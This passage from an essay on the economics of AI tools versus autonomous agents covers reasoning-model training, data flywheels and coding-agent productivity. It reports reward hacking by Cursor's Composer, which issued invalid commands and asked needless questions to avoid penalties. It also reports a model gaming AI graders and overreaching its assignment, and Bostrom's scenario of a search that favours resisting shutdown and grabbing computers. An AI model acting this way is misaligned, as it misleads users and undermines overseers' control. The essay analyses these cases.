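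The most useful result for the economic argument comes from a side experiment that separated choosing experiments from running them. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.84 when it described experiments for the coding agent and 0.80 when it wrote and ran the code itself, a difference well within the margin of error. Working alone cut the cost of AI use from $190 to $101 per attempt.

If a human technician replaced the coding agent, the researcher would be a tool by Karnofsky's definition. The technician would add delay, but perhaps not much. If the 40 hours consist of 40 one-hour experiments and each waits two minutes for approval, the project takes about 3% longer. The delay is much greater if the technician goes home at night, because experiments that finish in the evening wait until morning.

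### How much freedom does a system need?

Gathering information can involve very different amounts of freedom to act:

| Source of information | Possible harm | How a tool could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to the user | Wasted time | The user answers |
| Documents and databases | Leaked queries, misleading pages | Software looks things up but can change nothing |
| Code in a sandbox | Little, if the sandbox is secure | Software runs the code and reports the result |
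| Medical tests and laboratory experiments | Injury, expense, delay | A person approves each batch |
| Trials on customers, markets or machines | Losses from every bad trial | A person approves each trial or a limited program of them |

Gwern would count all of these as actions, and on that definition the evidence strongly favors agents. But a firm can ban unsupervised action and still let its software read. Karnofsky already allowed a tool to collect data through a small set of safe, predetermined actions. Such searches still have risks, since a query may reveal a company's plans and a web page may contain false information. But the software cannot send a payment or delete a file, so a mistake does no further harm unless somebody acts on it.

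The studies of diagnosis and research also measure how well a model chooses what information to gather, which is much narrower than freedom to act. In SDBench, a model can order a biopsy that nobody has to undergo. A hospital would want a doctor to approve a real biopsy, but the approval might take minutes when the laboratory takes days, so most of the benefit of choosing the test well would remain.

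Human approval becomes a serious obstacle when a system needs many quick trials and each depends on the last. In another of Gwern's examples, a robot arm has to learn to grip an object. Random movements would almost never succeed, so a fixed collection of them would contain very little to learn from. The arm has to try its best guess, adjust and try again, far too often for a person to approve every movement. Engineers can let it practice in a simulation, as AlphaGo did, if they can build one that is accurate enough. An investment fund can't use a simulation to learn how its own large orders move a share price, so it has to place some real ones.

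## Can a capable tool avoid choosing how it computes?

Even a system with no access to the outside world has to choose how to work on a question. Gwern counts such choices as actions, including those about training examples, the system's design and how to handle a single question. He therefore argues that agents give better answers as well as acting better.

Some of these choices are made before a customer receives the product. In an example from *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, a program learning to recognize pets has 99 photos of dogs and one of a cat. It would learn almost nothing from another dog photo, so it should request more cat photos. A developer can let an algorithm pick the photos, or the number of layers in the network, and then sell the finished program as a tool. The harder cases are choices a system makes every time it answers a question.

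### Attention, adaptive computation and learned search

Early neural translation systems compressed a whole sentence into one list of numbers before translating it. Attention, which researchers added in the mid-2010s, lets the system look back at the source sentence for each word it writes. The system scores every source word, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses the weighted mixture to pick the next word. If three source words score 3, 1 and 0, the standard formula gives them weights of about 84%, 11% and 4%. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, consists largely of attention.

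This kind of attention is a choice only in a loose sense, because a formula computes the attention weights. Ordinary training on correct answers adjusts the formula, without rewards or trial and error.

Adaptive computation is closer to a decision. An ordinary network takes the same number of steps on every input, whereas *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016) describes one that learns how many to take. The network produces a number between 0 and 1 after each step and stops once the total reaches a threshold just below 1. If the numbers are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, it stops after three steps. *Adaptively Aligned Image Captioning via Adaptive Attention Time* (2019) used the method in a program that can look at a picture several times before writing each word of a caption.

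If training penalized only errors, the network would compute for as long as possible, so training also penalizes each step. The results were quite sensitive to the size of this penalty. Gwern notes that the right penalty depends on the price of computing and the value of the answer, so somebody outside the network has to set it. Fojo, Campos and Giró-i-Nieto (2018) point out in *Comparing Fixed and Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks* that the method both lets the network take extra steps and trains it to choose how many. Better results might come entirely from the extra steps.

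In learned search, a system works out which possibilities to examine closely. A typical Go position has about 250 legal moves, so there are about 15.6 million ways to play the next three. If a network picks five promising moves each time, only 125 remain. AlphaGo used one network to suggest moves and another to estimate who was winning, and it mostly searched the promising lines.

### Learning to reason from rewards

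Language models now do something similar in text. A reasoning model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and may try an approach, check the result and start again. Developers train it by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as math problems with a numerical solution. In a common method, the model attempts each problem several times, the program marks each attempt right or wrong, and training makes the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely. The program grades only the answer, but if backtracking often leads to a correct one, the model learns to backtrack more.

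*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tracks a model through this training. The researchers started with DeepSeek-V3 Base, which had learned by predicting text, and gave it no human examples of good reasoning. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American math competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also became much longer, and it wrote "wait" more often as it reconsidered earlier steps. Some of the improvement may come from presenting answers in the expected form, which the training also rewarded.

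The finished DeepSeek-R1 model could not use a search engine or a calculator, and it only gave people answers. Any gains came from better choices in the text it generated.

Longer reasoning helps only if the model uses it well. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy et al., 2025) found this using Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player could make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. After identical reinforcement learning, a small Qwen model solved about 60% of the puzzles and a Llama model of the same size about 30%. Qwen already tended to check its work and abandon failing approaches before this training.

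Gandhi and colleagues then showed Llama examples of these habits before repeating the training, and Llama caught up with Qwen. It did about as well when every example ended in a wrong answer. When the examples were meaningless filler of the same length, Llama stayed at 30% to 35%. The experiment covers only two small models and one game, but it separates the amount of computation from how the model uses it.

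### How long should a model think?

Companies sell thinking time as a setting. *Exstill* (2026) cites a small Qwen3 model that scored 55.9 on graduate-level science questions with thinking turned on and 41.7 with it off. *LLM-as-Jev* (2026) tested a similar model with several limits on the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) it could use for reasoning. The first 256 tokens did not significantly improve accuracy, because the model spent them restating the task. Accuracy rose steadily beyond 512 tokens and reached 94.8% at 4,096, about the same as the much larger GPT-5.6 Sol.

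*GIM* (2026) compared leading models at different settings and found that extra thinking helped most with reasoning and least with recalling or looking up knowledge.

In all these tests, a person chose the amount of thinking. The tests show that more computation often helps, which is weaker than Gwern's claim that a system gains by choosing for itself. Guo and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 did use fewer tokens on simple tasks than on complex ones, though it still overthought some easy questions.

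*Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (2026) tested how well models choose where to use their computation by giving them an exam with one token budget for all the questions. A good strategy would be to skip a hard question worth one point to leave tokens for an easier one worth ten. The models mostly worked through the questions in order, used too many tokens on the early ones and ignored the point values. Asking them to plan first made them spread their tokens more evenly, but they still did not focus on the most valuable questions.

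More thinking can even make results worse. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) cites a comparison of agents in which higher effort settings reduced accuracy in most runs. Newer models may be more efficient. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens.

Models also have to decide what to remember. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. It scored 99.9%, at a lower effort setting and a lower cost, when the software around it automatically preserved its earlier reasoning and condensed long conversations. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar improvement for GPT-5.6 Sol. Condensing a conversation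 still involves selecting what to keep, but here a rule that engineers wrote did much better than leaving the selection entirely to the model.

### New ability or better reliability?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it more consistent. To find out, they give the model k attempts at each problem and count the problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of solving the problem is:

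1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds 1% of the time on each attempt therefore has a 92% chance of at least one success in 256.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning in math, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but the original models overtook them when both had enough attempts. On one math benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) solved about 9% more of the problems than the trained version when each had 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but somewhat reduces the variety of its solutions.

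*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proposes scoring a model's reasoning as well as its final answer, since a model may reach the right number through bad reasoning. Yue and colleagues had checked reasoning by hand for the hardest problems that each model solved on a grade-school benchmark. They found at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of 25 problems with the original model and 23 of 25 with the trained one. Lucky guesses don't explain the result on these problems, although the sample is small.

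Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, offer a different explanation. In standard training, a model might make eight attempts at each problem. If it succeeds once, its success rate is probably high enough that it would almost certainly solve the problem in 256 attempts. Further training on that problem can't improve the 256-attempt score, but it does make the model's answers less varied. Chen and colleagues therefore gave the most weight to problems where all eight attempts had failed, less to those with one to three successes, and none to the rest:

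| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500, 1 attempt | MATH-500, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 64.5% | 96.2% | 7.4% | 53.3% |
| After a standard method (GRPO) | 77.5% | 93.0% | 10.8% | 46.7% |
| After Chen and colleagues' method | 75.6% | 96.6% | 9.9% | 63.3% |

The standard method reproduces the pattern Yue and colleagues found, while the new method improves all four scores. But the AIME has only 30 problems, so the last column represents 16, 14 and 19 problems solved.

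Chen and colleagues also found that, after standard training, the model solved some problems it hadn't solved before but stopped solving a larger number. They counted a problem as unsolved if the model failed all 256 attempts. A problem that the model solves once in a thousand attempts would meet that definition 77% of the time, so the training may have made some rare successes more common instead of creating new ones.

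Recent work still reports the original result. *What Broke & Why* (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model and found that its score rose by 2.1 percentage points with one attempt but fell from 66.7% to 63.3% with 64 attempts. A review, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), describes a consensus that the outcome depends on the starting point. Training makes the model more consistent where it already succeeds, and may unlock new behavior near the edge of its ability.

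The difference often doesn't matter to a buyer. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, it needs 100 attempts on average, and someone has to identify the one that worked. A programmer might have automated tests for this, but a lawyer would have to read 100 drafts. Raising the success rate to 50% cuts the average to two attempts. Both sides of the dispute accept that training brings gains of this kind, and Gwern claimed just such a gain: better answers from the same amount of computing.

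The experiments also involve fairly small models. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem. An untrained version might have produced the same proof after enough attempts, but if that would have taken billions, the training has in practice added an ability. A tool can also deliver such a proof, because a mathematician only has to read it.

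### Does internal choice make a system an agent?

Karnofsky's definition of a tool puts all choices about how to compute in the first step, where the system calculates what to recommend. Any workable definition has to allow these choices, because if a person spent one second approving each token of a 4,096-token chain of thought, a single answer would take 68 minutes.

Choosing a computation arguably differs in kind from pursuing a goal in the world. A route planner examines and rejects thousands of routes, but it scores them by travel time and would give the same directions if the driver planned to stay home. Similarly, training on math problems rewards a correct answer whatever the reader does with it, so neither objective rewards changing what people do.

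YouTube's recommendations show where this stops being true. According to a 2019 talk that Gwern cites, YouTube replaced a system that predicted the next video with one that used reinforcement learning to account for the later effects of its recommendations. The speaker said "we can really lead the users toward a different state" and called the change YouTube's largest single launch improvement in two years. Both systems displayed suggestions and left the choice to the viewer, so both were tools by Karnofsky's definition, but the second was rewarded in training for its influence on people. What training rewards therefore seems to matter more than how many choices the system makes while it computes.

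Bostrom worries that a powerful enough search could cross this line without anyone rewarding it for influence. If a program scores plans only by their chance of finding a solution on time, then acquiring more computers and stopping people from switching it off would score well.

This can cause harm only if the search also considers actions in the world and something carries out the plan. AlphaGo doesn't meet the first condition, because its search covered only moves in Go. A language model can write any plan, so its users are protected only if nothing carries out a harmful one. If the model has no access to other software, its plan remains text until a person acts on it.

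So far, the evidence for Bostrom's worry is mixed. Guo and colleagues list overthinking and mixing languages among the problems with DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, and they do not mention attempts to gain resources. That is only mildly reassuring, because extra resources would not have helped the model with math problems. The exam experiment suggests that models still manage their own computation badly, whereas Bostrom had in mind a program that manages it very well.

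On the other side, Gwern considered the worry mostly theoretical until GPT-3, an early language model trained only to predict text, turned out to be good at imitating agents. Current models also show signs of satisfying the letter of a criterion in ways nobody wanted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user intended, and that it often goes beyond its assignment. This is one commentator's judgment, and pleasing a grader is far less serious than seizing computers. But it is the same kind of failure, and it can spoil a tool's advice as well as an agent's actions.

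### Training and use are separate decisions

Gwern is right that developers who refuse to train systems with reinforcement learning will have worse tools. A company that sold the model behind DeepSeek-R1 without this training would have offered 15.6% accuracy on the AIME, while a competitor that used it would have offered 77.9%.

But a customer who wants only advice can buy the better model too, because its training is already finished and it can display its answer and wait. So firms that use tools don't fall behind in this respect, and Gwern's second dimension is a reason for them to buy better-trained tools instead of switching to agents.

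A tool may not need its own reinforcement learning. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on the written reasoning of a stronger model, a method called distillation, outperformed its original version no matter how many attempts each was given. The distilled model learned from fixed examples, although the stronger model first had to learn by trial and error.

Yue and colleagues also suggest that models may need to interact with an environment over many turns to discover new ways of reasoning. If so, developers will have to let models act during training, perhaps in a sandbox or a simulation. A law against such training would then make tools worse, but tools could reason just as well under a law that only barred finished products from acting unsupervised. Agents could still gain the advantage if the best training came from real work for customers, because a company that sold only advice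 would see much less of the results.

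## Do agents gain a lasting lead from the data of their own use?

If real work makes good training material, the company whose agents do the most work could end up with the best agents. Businesspeople call this a data flywheel, a loop in which use produces data, the data improves the product, and the better product attracts more use.

With a coding agent, the loop starts when a programmer asks the agent to fix a bug. The agent edits the program and runs it, and the logs record whether the fix worked and whether the programmer kept it. The agent's developer turns these results into rewards for training the next version. If that version fixes more bugs, programmers give it more work, which produces more logs.

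For this loop to favor agents over tools, an agent's records must teach more than a tool's.

### What is special about an agent's records?

A tool's developer often doesn't learn the results of the tool's advice. If a program suggests a treatment, the doctor may choose a different one, and the patient may recover months later without anyone telling the developer. An agent has to observe the result of each action to choose the next one.

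In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) expect AI to learn mainly from results of this kind. They argue that when people rate an AI's answers without trying them, the AI can't discover strategies that its raters fail to appreciate. For example, they would improve a cake recipe using feedback from someone who ate the cake rather than from an expert who only read the recipe.

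An agent's records also include its own mistakes. Suppose a system learns by copying experts and has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step. The experts rarely made such mistakes, so the system has no examples of how to recover, and after its first mistake every later step is wrong too. It then averages about two wrong steps in a 20-step job and about seven in a 40-step job. If it had learned through practice to recover by the next step, the averages would be 0.2 and 0.4. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* cites a 2010 result by Ross and Bagnell that losses of this kind grow with the square of the job's length.

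Some data doesn't exist until an agent acts. The company x.ai made an agent that arranged meetings by email. Its founder, Dennis Mortensen, said in 2015 that Google's vast collection of emails and calendars had no useful data for this because it contained no negotiations between an agent and a person. Mortensen had an obvious interest in saying so, but Hagiu and Wright, in *Is knowledge power?*, use his remark as an example of how a large company's existing data may not suit a new product.

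However, a system can learn from outcomes without being autonomous. One of Silver and Sutton's examples is a health assistant that tracks a person's sleep and activity through a wearable device and recommends changes. It is a tool by Karnofsky's definition, because the person decides whether to follow the advice. Learning depends mainly on whether the developer can observe the outcome, which may be easier with a tool that has good sensors than with an agent that lacks them.

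### YouTube's recommendations

Gwern's example of an agent replacing a tool is YouTube's switch to reinforcement learning for its recommendations. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes how the system scored each recommendation. It gave a video a score of zero if the viewer didn't click it, and otherwise scored it by what the viewer did over the next 4 to 10 hours, such as how long they spent watching.

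The system learned mostly from other programs' recommendations, which can be misleading. In one simulation, Chen and colleagues used ten items worth 1 to 10 points, and records in which the worst items appeared most often. By their formula, a system trained on these records without correction would recommend the best item less than 5% of the time. When they gave more weight to choices that the new system favored but the old programs had rarely made, the new system learned to choose the best item every time.

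*Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) uses off-policy correction to train a recommender that has only another system's records to learn from. This weakens the claim that a system needs records of its own actions. However, the correction can't reveal what would have happened after a choice that nobody tried.

Chen and colleagues also tested the value of trying unusual choices. They added some randomness to the recommendations for 5% of users and trained a model partly on the results. Viewing time in this group rose by 0.07%. In later tests, the correction increased the number of videos viewed by 0.53% but had no significant effect on viewing time. A version designed for pages with several recommendations raised viewing time by 0.85%. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that these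 gains can't be added together, because each improved system became the baseline for the next test. None of the tests measured the effect of the original switch away from predicting the next video.

The New York Times' *The Making of a YouTube Radical* (2019) reported that Chen, the speaker Gwern quotes, said the new system increased views by nearly 1%. It also reported that a YouTube spokesman disputed her claim that this was the company's most successful launch in two years. A 1% increase is worth a lot of money to YouTube, but a rival wouldn't fail without it. Since the new system was still a tool, the case also shows the value of training a tool on outcomes more than that of replacing it with an agent.

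### Cursor's two flywheels

Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains both a tool and an agent on live feedback from users. The tool, Tab, suggests the programmer's next edit, which they can accept with one key. The agent, Composer, edits files and runs commands itself.

Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of Tab's reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75 points, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing scores zero. If p is the chance that the programmer accepts, the expected score for showing a suggestion is:

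0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Training therefore teaches the model to show a suggestion only when the chance is above 25%. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes rewarding the Composer agent based on users' responses to its work.

| | Tab (tool) | Composer (agent) |
|---|---|---|
| Time to release a version and collect data, or complete a training cycle | 1.5 to 2 hours | About 5 hours |
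| Main result | 21% fewer suggestions, with a 28% higher acceptance rate | 2.28% increase in edits that stay in the code |
| Other result | – | 3.13% decrease in dissatisfied replies |

The two products' results measure different things, so they don't show which one improved more. Tab showed 21% fewer suggestions and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate, which implies that they accepted only about 1% more suggestions in total (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Most of the benefit came from showing fewer unwanted suggestions.

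The tool has the faster loop and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Each suggestion it shows gets a clear yes or no within seconds. Composer's feedback is harder to interpret, because a programmer may keep an edit with a hidden bug or complain about a good edit when the original request was unclear. Jackson and colleagues say the feedback is noisy enough to require large batches of data, which favors companies with many users.

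Composer also learned to exploit the rewards. Cursor initially discarded examples in which the agent issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue one when it was likely to fail a task. Later, it learned to ask clarifying questions to avoid risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Cursor's engineers fixed both problems. The first problem shows that an agent's records include its failures only if the developer takes care to keep them.

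Cursor's results show that live feedback can improve a product, but not that the improvements attract more users, whose data then brings further improvements large enough to keep competitors behind.

### How much is a data lead worth?

A common way to describe diminishing returns is to assume that the error rate falls as a power of the amount of data, D:

error rate = A × D^(−b)

Here A is a constant, and b measures how quickly more data reduces the error rate. Suppose a company has an error rate of 10% and the market leader has ten times as much data. The table shows the leader's error rate for several invented values of b.

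| b | Leader's error rate | Increase in data needed to halve an error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 8.9% | About a million times |
| 0.1 | 7.9% | 1,024 times |
| 0.3 | 5.0% | 10 times |
| 0.5 | 3.2% | 4 times |

If b is 0.1, a tenfold lead in data lowers the error rate by only 2.1 percentage points. The gap also shrinks as both companies collect more data. If each collects a thousand times as much as before, their error rates fall to 5% and 4%, even though the leader still has ten times as much as its rival.

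A small lead matters more in long tasks. If a task has 20 steps and any error ruins it, an agent with a 10% error rate per step succeeds 12% of the time, while one with a 7.9% error rate succeeds 19% of the time. The difference is smaller once agents become reliable. With error rates of 1% and 0.79%, the agents succeed 82% and 85% of the time.

Hagiu and Wright add that a product's value may not rise in proportion to its accuracy. A self-driving system that is right 90% of the time isn't safe to use, so removing the last few errors may be worth more than all the earlier improvement. The rare situations that cause those errors, such as dust storms, also take the most driving to encounter. This is a good argument for a data advantage in agents that work without review, because nobody corrects their remaining mistakes.

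But some agents gain little from extra data. A smart thermostat is a simple agent, because it sets the temperature itself, and it learns its owner's preferences quickly. Hagiu and Wright think this helps explain why Nest, which made the first smart thermostat, now faces strong competition. Google Maps, a tool, gains much more from its users' data, because traffic keeps changing and every driver's data helps the others.

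There is little direct evidence on how large these advantages are. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a think tank skeptical of antitrust intervention, says economists have done few empirical studies. Hagiu and Wright do cite a 2018 study by Schaefer and colleagues, which found that search results improve with data on earlier searches and that personal data is especially valuable.

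### How a newcomer can overtake the leader

In *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage* (2020), Hagiu and Wright model two firms that improve their products with customer data. Each product's value is its worth without any data, plus an amount that grows with past sales up to a limit. Each firm sets its price knowing that sales today will improve its product later.

If a firm learns from the combined data of all its customers, winning customers in one period increases its advantage in the next, so it keeps winning them, an effect called the flywheel. But a firm that starts with less data can still win the first period if it has more left to learn.

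For example, suppose the leader's product is worth $14 a year to each customer and can't improve further. A newcomer's product is worth $10 now but will be worth $16 after a year of use. Both cost the same to produce. The newcomer has to charge $4 less than the leader in the first year but can charge $2 more in each later year. If the leader sells at cost, the newcomer loses $4 per customer in the first year and earns $2 in each later year. This is worthwhile if a dollar next year is worth more than about 67 cents today, so an investor who values it at 90 cents would pay for the discount.

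Like Hagiu and Wright's model, the example assumes that customers and investors know how good the product will become. If they don't, the newcomer may not be able to raise the money. The model also treats tools and agents alike, so a company that learns quickly can overtake one with more data, whichever of the two sells agents.

### What weakens the loop?

Many business customers don't want a supplier to use their data to improve a product that their competitors can buy. *Feedback loops and competitive advantage* (Hagiu, 2024) notes that OpenAI and others offer companies customized models that keep each customer's data separate. Such a model may improve with the customer's data, which gives that customer a reason to stay, but the data doesn't help the supplier win other customers. Customers may object especially strongly to sharing data when the product is an agent, because agents often need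 access to a company's emails, files and accounts.

Slow results are another obstacle. Hagiu lists lending and venture investing as fields with weak feedback loops, since a loan may take years to fail. An agent that makes loans has to wait as long for the results as a tool that recommends them. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback on coding agents to become less frequent as the agents take on longer tasks, but more informative because users will judge a finished result.

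Developers can also get experience without customers. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that proves mathematical theorems, began with about a hundred thousand human proofs. According to Silver and Sutton, it then generated a hundred million more by working with software that checks proofs. Cursor trains Composer mainly in simulated coding environments and uses live feedback to make up for what the simulations leave out. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano says the simulations have to resemble a user's computer very closely, because the model can sometimes tell that an environment is fake.

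Jackson and colleagues find that the computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. So the data a company can get only from real use is mostly about how people respond. Tools collect plenty of this data, because people respond to every piece of advice they see.

Competitors can also copy what the leader has learned. They can imitate visible features or train their own models on the leader's outputs, as in Yue and colleagues' distillation experiments. Improvements that stay inside the company, such as a better way to assign calls to staff, are harder to copy. Newcomers can also start from a free model. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5, which Cursor built on Kimi K2.5, a free model from the Chinese company Moonshot, rivals leading models at a fraction of the price. Cursor already had many users, so the case shows that a company can catch up without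 training a model from scratch, but not that it can do so without user data.

Economists disagree about how much data protects a company from competitors. Mercatus Center's *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* argues that developers can buy training data or get it free, so access to data doesn't currently keep new companies out of generative AI. Radsch (2026), in *Layered Data Layered Power*, responds to this kind of argument by distinguishing a stock of data from control over the products that will generate more of it, and sees that control as a source of growing market power. The distinction matters for agents because a competitor can buy old records, but they won't show how customers react to its own new version.

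### Who gets the advantage?

Most agents don't learn permanently from each job they do. Silver and Sutton write that little or no information usually carries over from one session with a language model to the next. An agent that does a company's accounts in March may therefore be no better at them in April, unless someone saves its notes or the developer releases a new version. When the developer retrains the model, the company's competitors can buy the improved version too.

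The data from agents' use therefore helps companies that sell AI more than it helps companies that use agents. A law firm that delegates its research to an agent may help the supplier build a better model, but a rival firm can use the same model to advise its lawyers. The rival gets much of the benefit of the agent's experience without letting an agent act. This benefit depends on somebody else using agents, so a country that banned them entirely might lose data that its tools could have learned from, unless developers could import the models or simulate the work.

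The supplier that observes the most useful outcomes and can learn from them fastest has the advantage. Agents have a head start in jobs such as negotiating by email, where the system's own actions create the data. In traffic prediction and code completion, a popular tool already gets plenty of data from its users, which improves the tool and attracts more of them. A new agent with few users would have trouble matching it.

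## What has delegating to agents delivered in software development?

Software development offers the best evidence on whether agents outperform tools in practice. Programmers have had AI tools since 2022 and agents since early 2025, and the websites that store their code keep detailed records of each stage of the work. A programmer saves a small set of changes as a commit, then submits one or more commits as a pull request. Once colleagues accept it, the changes become part of the project, whose developers periodically publish a new version, called a release. Commits measure activity, while releases are closer to what customers pay for.

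### A tool and two kinds of agent

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) uses the same method to compare three generations of AI programming products. Autocomplete suggests code as a programmer types, so it is a tool by Karnofsky's definition. Interactive agents edit files and run code while the programmer watches. Autonomous agents accept a task, work on it alone and return a pull request. The study covers more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, and uses Microsoft's internal data and the traces that agents leave in public projects to determine when each developer started using each product.

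The developers chose whether to use AI, so the researchers needed a comparison group. They matched each adopter with a developer who never adopted the product, had been about as active over the previous 12 weeks, and had submitted a pull request on the same date one year earlier. They used the earlier date because someone who appeared not to use AI in 2025 might have been using it privately. They then compared how much each person's output had changed 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, when the first burst of experimentation was over.

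| Measure | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% | 1,628% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% | 290% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 179% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | 148% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 53% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | – | 30% |

Autocomplete alone raised commits by about 40%. Adding interactive agents brought the increase to about 140%, and adding autonomous agents as well brought it to about 180%. But the total increase was only about 50% for projects and 30% for releases. The totals are rough because they add up estimates for different groups of people. The last row has no figure for autonomous agents because they can't publish releases themselves.

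Taken at face value, the totals imply that a developer with autocomplete and interactive agents publishes about 18% more releases than one with autocomplete alone (1.305 ÷ 1.102). Measured by commits, the advantage would be about 80%. An 18% advantage could still matter a great deal in a competitive market, but the gains varied between products. Releases rose by 29% among Claude Code users and by 0.2% among users of OpenAI's Codex, even though the Codex users' commits rose by 94%. Demirer and colleagues could not tell whether the products or the people who chose them caused such differences.

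The averages also give every developer equal weight. If one person goes from one commit a week to two and another goes from 100 to 110, the average increase is 55%, but total commits rise by only 11%. Interactive agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active quarter. Autonomous agents raised them by 105% and just 7%, so in 2025 handing over whole tasks added little to the output of the people who programmed most.

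Self-selection could still inflate the results, since people may start using an agent just as they begin a busy period. To test for this, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to two products without AI. Developers who subscribed to GitHub Pro soon returned to roughly their earlier level of activity. Those who adopted Docker, which packages programs so that they run on any computer, settled at 23% more commits. Some of that increase may come from Docker helping programmers, so 23% is probably an upper limit on the bias. Most of the agents' effect on commits would remain after subtracting a bias of that size. The effect on releases is much less certain because it is so small, although the two products without AI also had smaller effects than the AI products at every stage.

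The release estimate also excludes most developers, because they published no releases in the 11 weeks before adoption. It would not count someone who finished a first program with an agent's help, for example. The study covers only public projects, and most of its evidence on agents comes from 2025. Among the earliest users of Claude Code, the effect on commits rose sharply after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 that November, so current agents probably increase coding by more than the study measured.

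### Why does so much of the gain disappear?

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a weak-link model, in which the stage of a process that improves least limits the gains from improving the other stages. If AI writes code faster but people review it at the same speed, unreviewed code piles up.

The size of this effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, a number for how easily one input replaces another. At zero, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like car bodies and engines. Above one, a large enough supply of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. Suppose AI multiplies the output of one stage by A, while people put the same effort into the next stage as before. The next stage's output then grows by a factor of:

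[w × A^ρ + (1 − w)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

Here σ is the elasticity and w is the weight of the earlier stage, between 0 and 1. Demirer and colleagues estimate that σ is about 0.25 in software development, so ρ is about −3.

For example, suppose writing code and reviewing it are two stages with equal weight. If AI raises the output of the first stage 2.8-fold, matching the 180% increase in commits, final output grows by a factor of (0.5 ÷ 2.8³ + 0.5)^(−1/3), or about 1.24. Even unlimited code would raise that factor only to 0.5^(−1/3), or about 1.26, a gain of 26% instead of 24%.

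With an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula becomes 1 ÷ ((1 − w) + w ÷ A). This is Amdahl's law, where 1 − w is the share of time that approvals take and A is the speedup of everything else. The next table shows the increase in final output for two equally weighted stages.

| Elasticity | First stage 2.8 times as productive | First stage 10 times as productive | Unlimited first stage |
|---|---|---|---|
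| 0.25 (estimate for software) | 24% | 26% | 26% |
| 0.5 (Amdahl's law) | 47% | 82% | 100% |
| 0.75 | 60% | 155% | 700% |
| 1 | 67% | 216% | No limit |

The speedup in software development therefore seems more limited than Amdahl's law implies. One likely reason is that Amdahl's law describes a single job, in which saving time at one stage lets the next start sooner. In a software team, one programmer often saves time while another gets extra code to review.

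Demirer and colleagues estimated the elasticity from autocomplete because autocomplete helps only with writing code. An elasticity (σ) of about 0.25 and a weight (w) of about 0.75 at every stage best fit the drop from a 228% increase in lines of code to the smaller increases at later stages. Applying the formula five times in a row gives the results below.

| Stage | Measured increase with autocomplete | Increase from the formula | Formula's limit with unlimited code |
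|---|---|---|---|
| Files | 51% | 54% | 59% |
| Commits | 36% | 30% | 32% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 19% | 20% |
| Projects | 14% | 13% | 14% |
| Releases | 10% | 9% | 9% |

The formula fits the five measurements decently, but it has two adjustable numbers. Demirer and colleagues describe the model as highly stylized and the result as suggestive. The formula also assumes that people do not shift their effort between stages, though they surely do to some extent.

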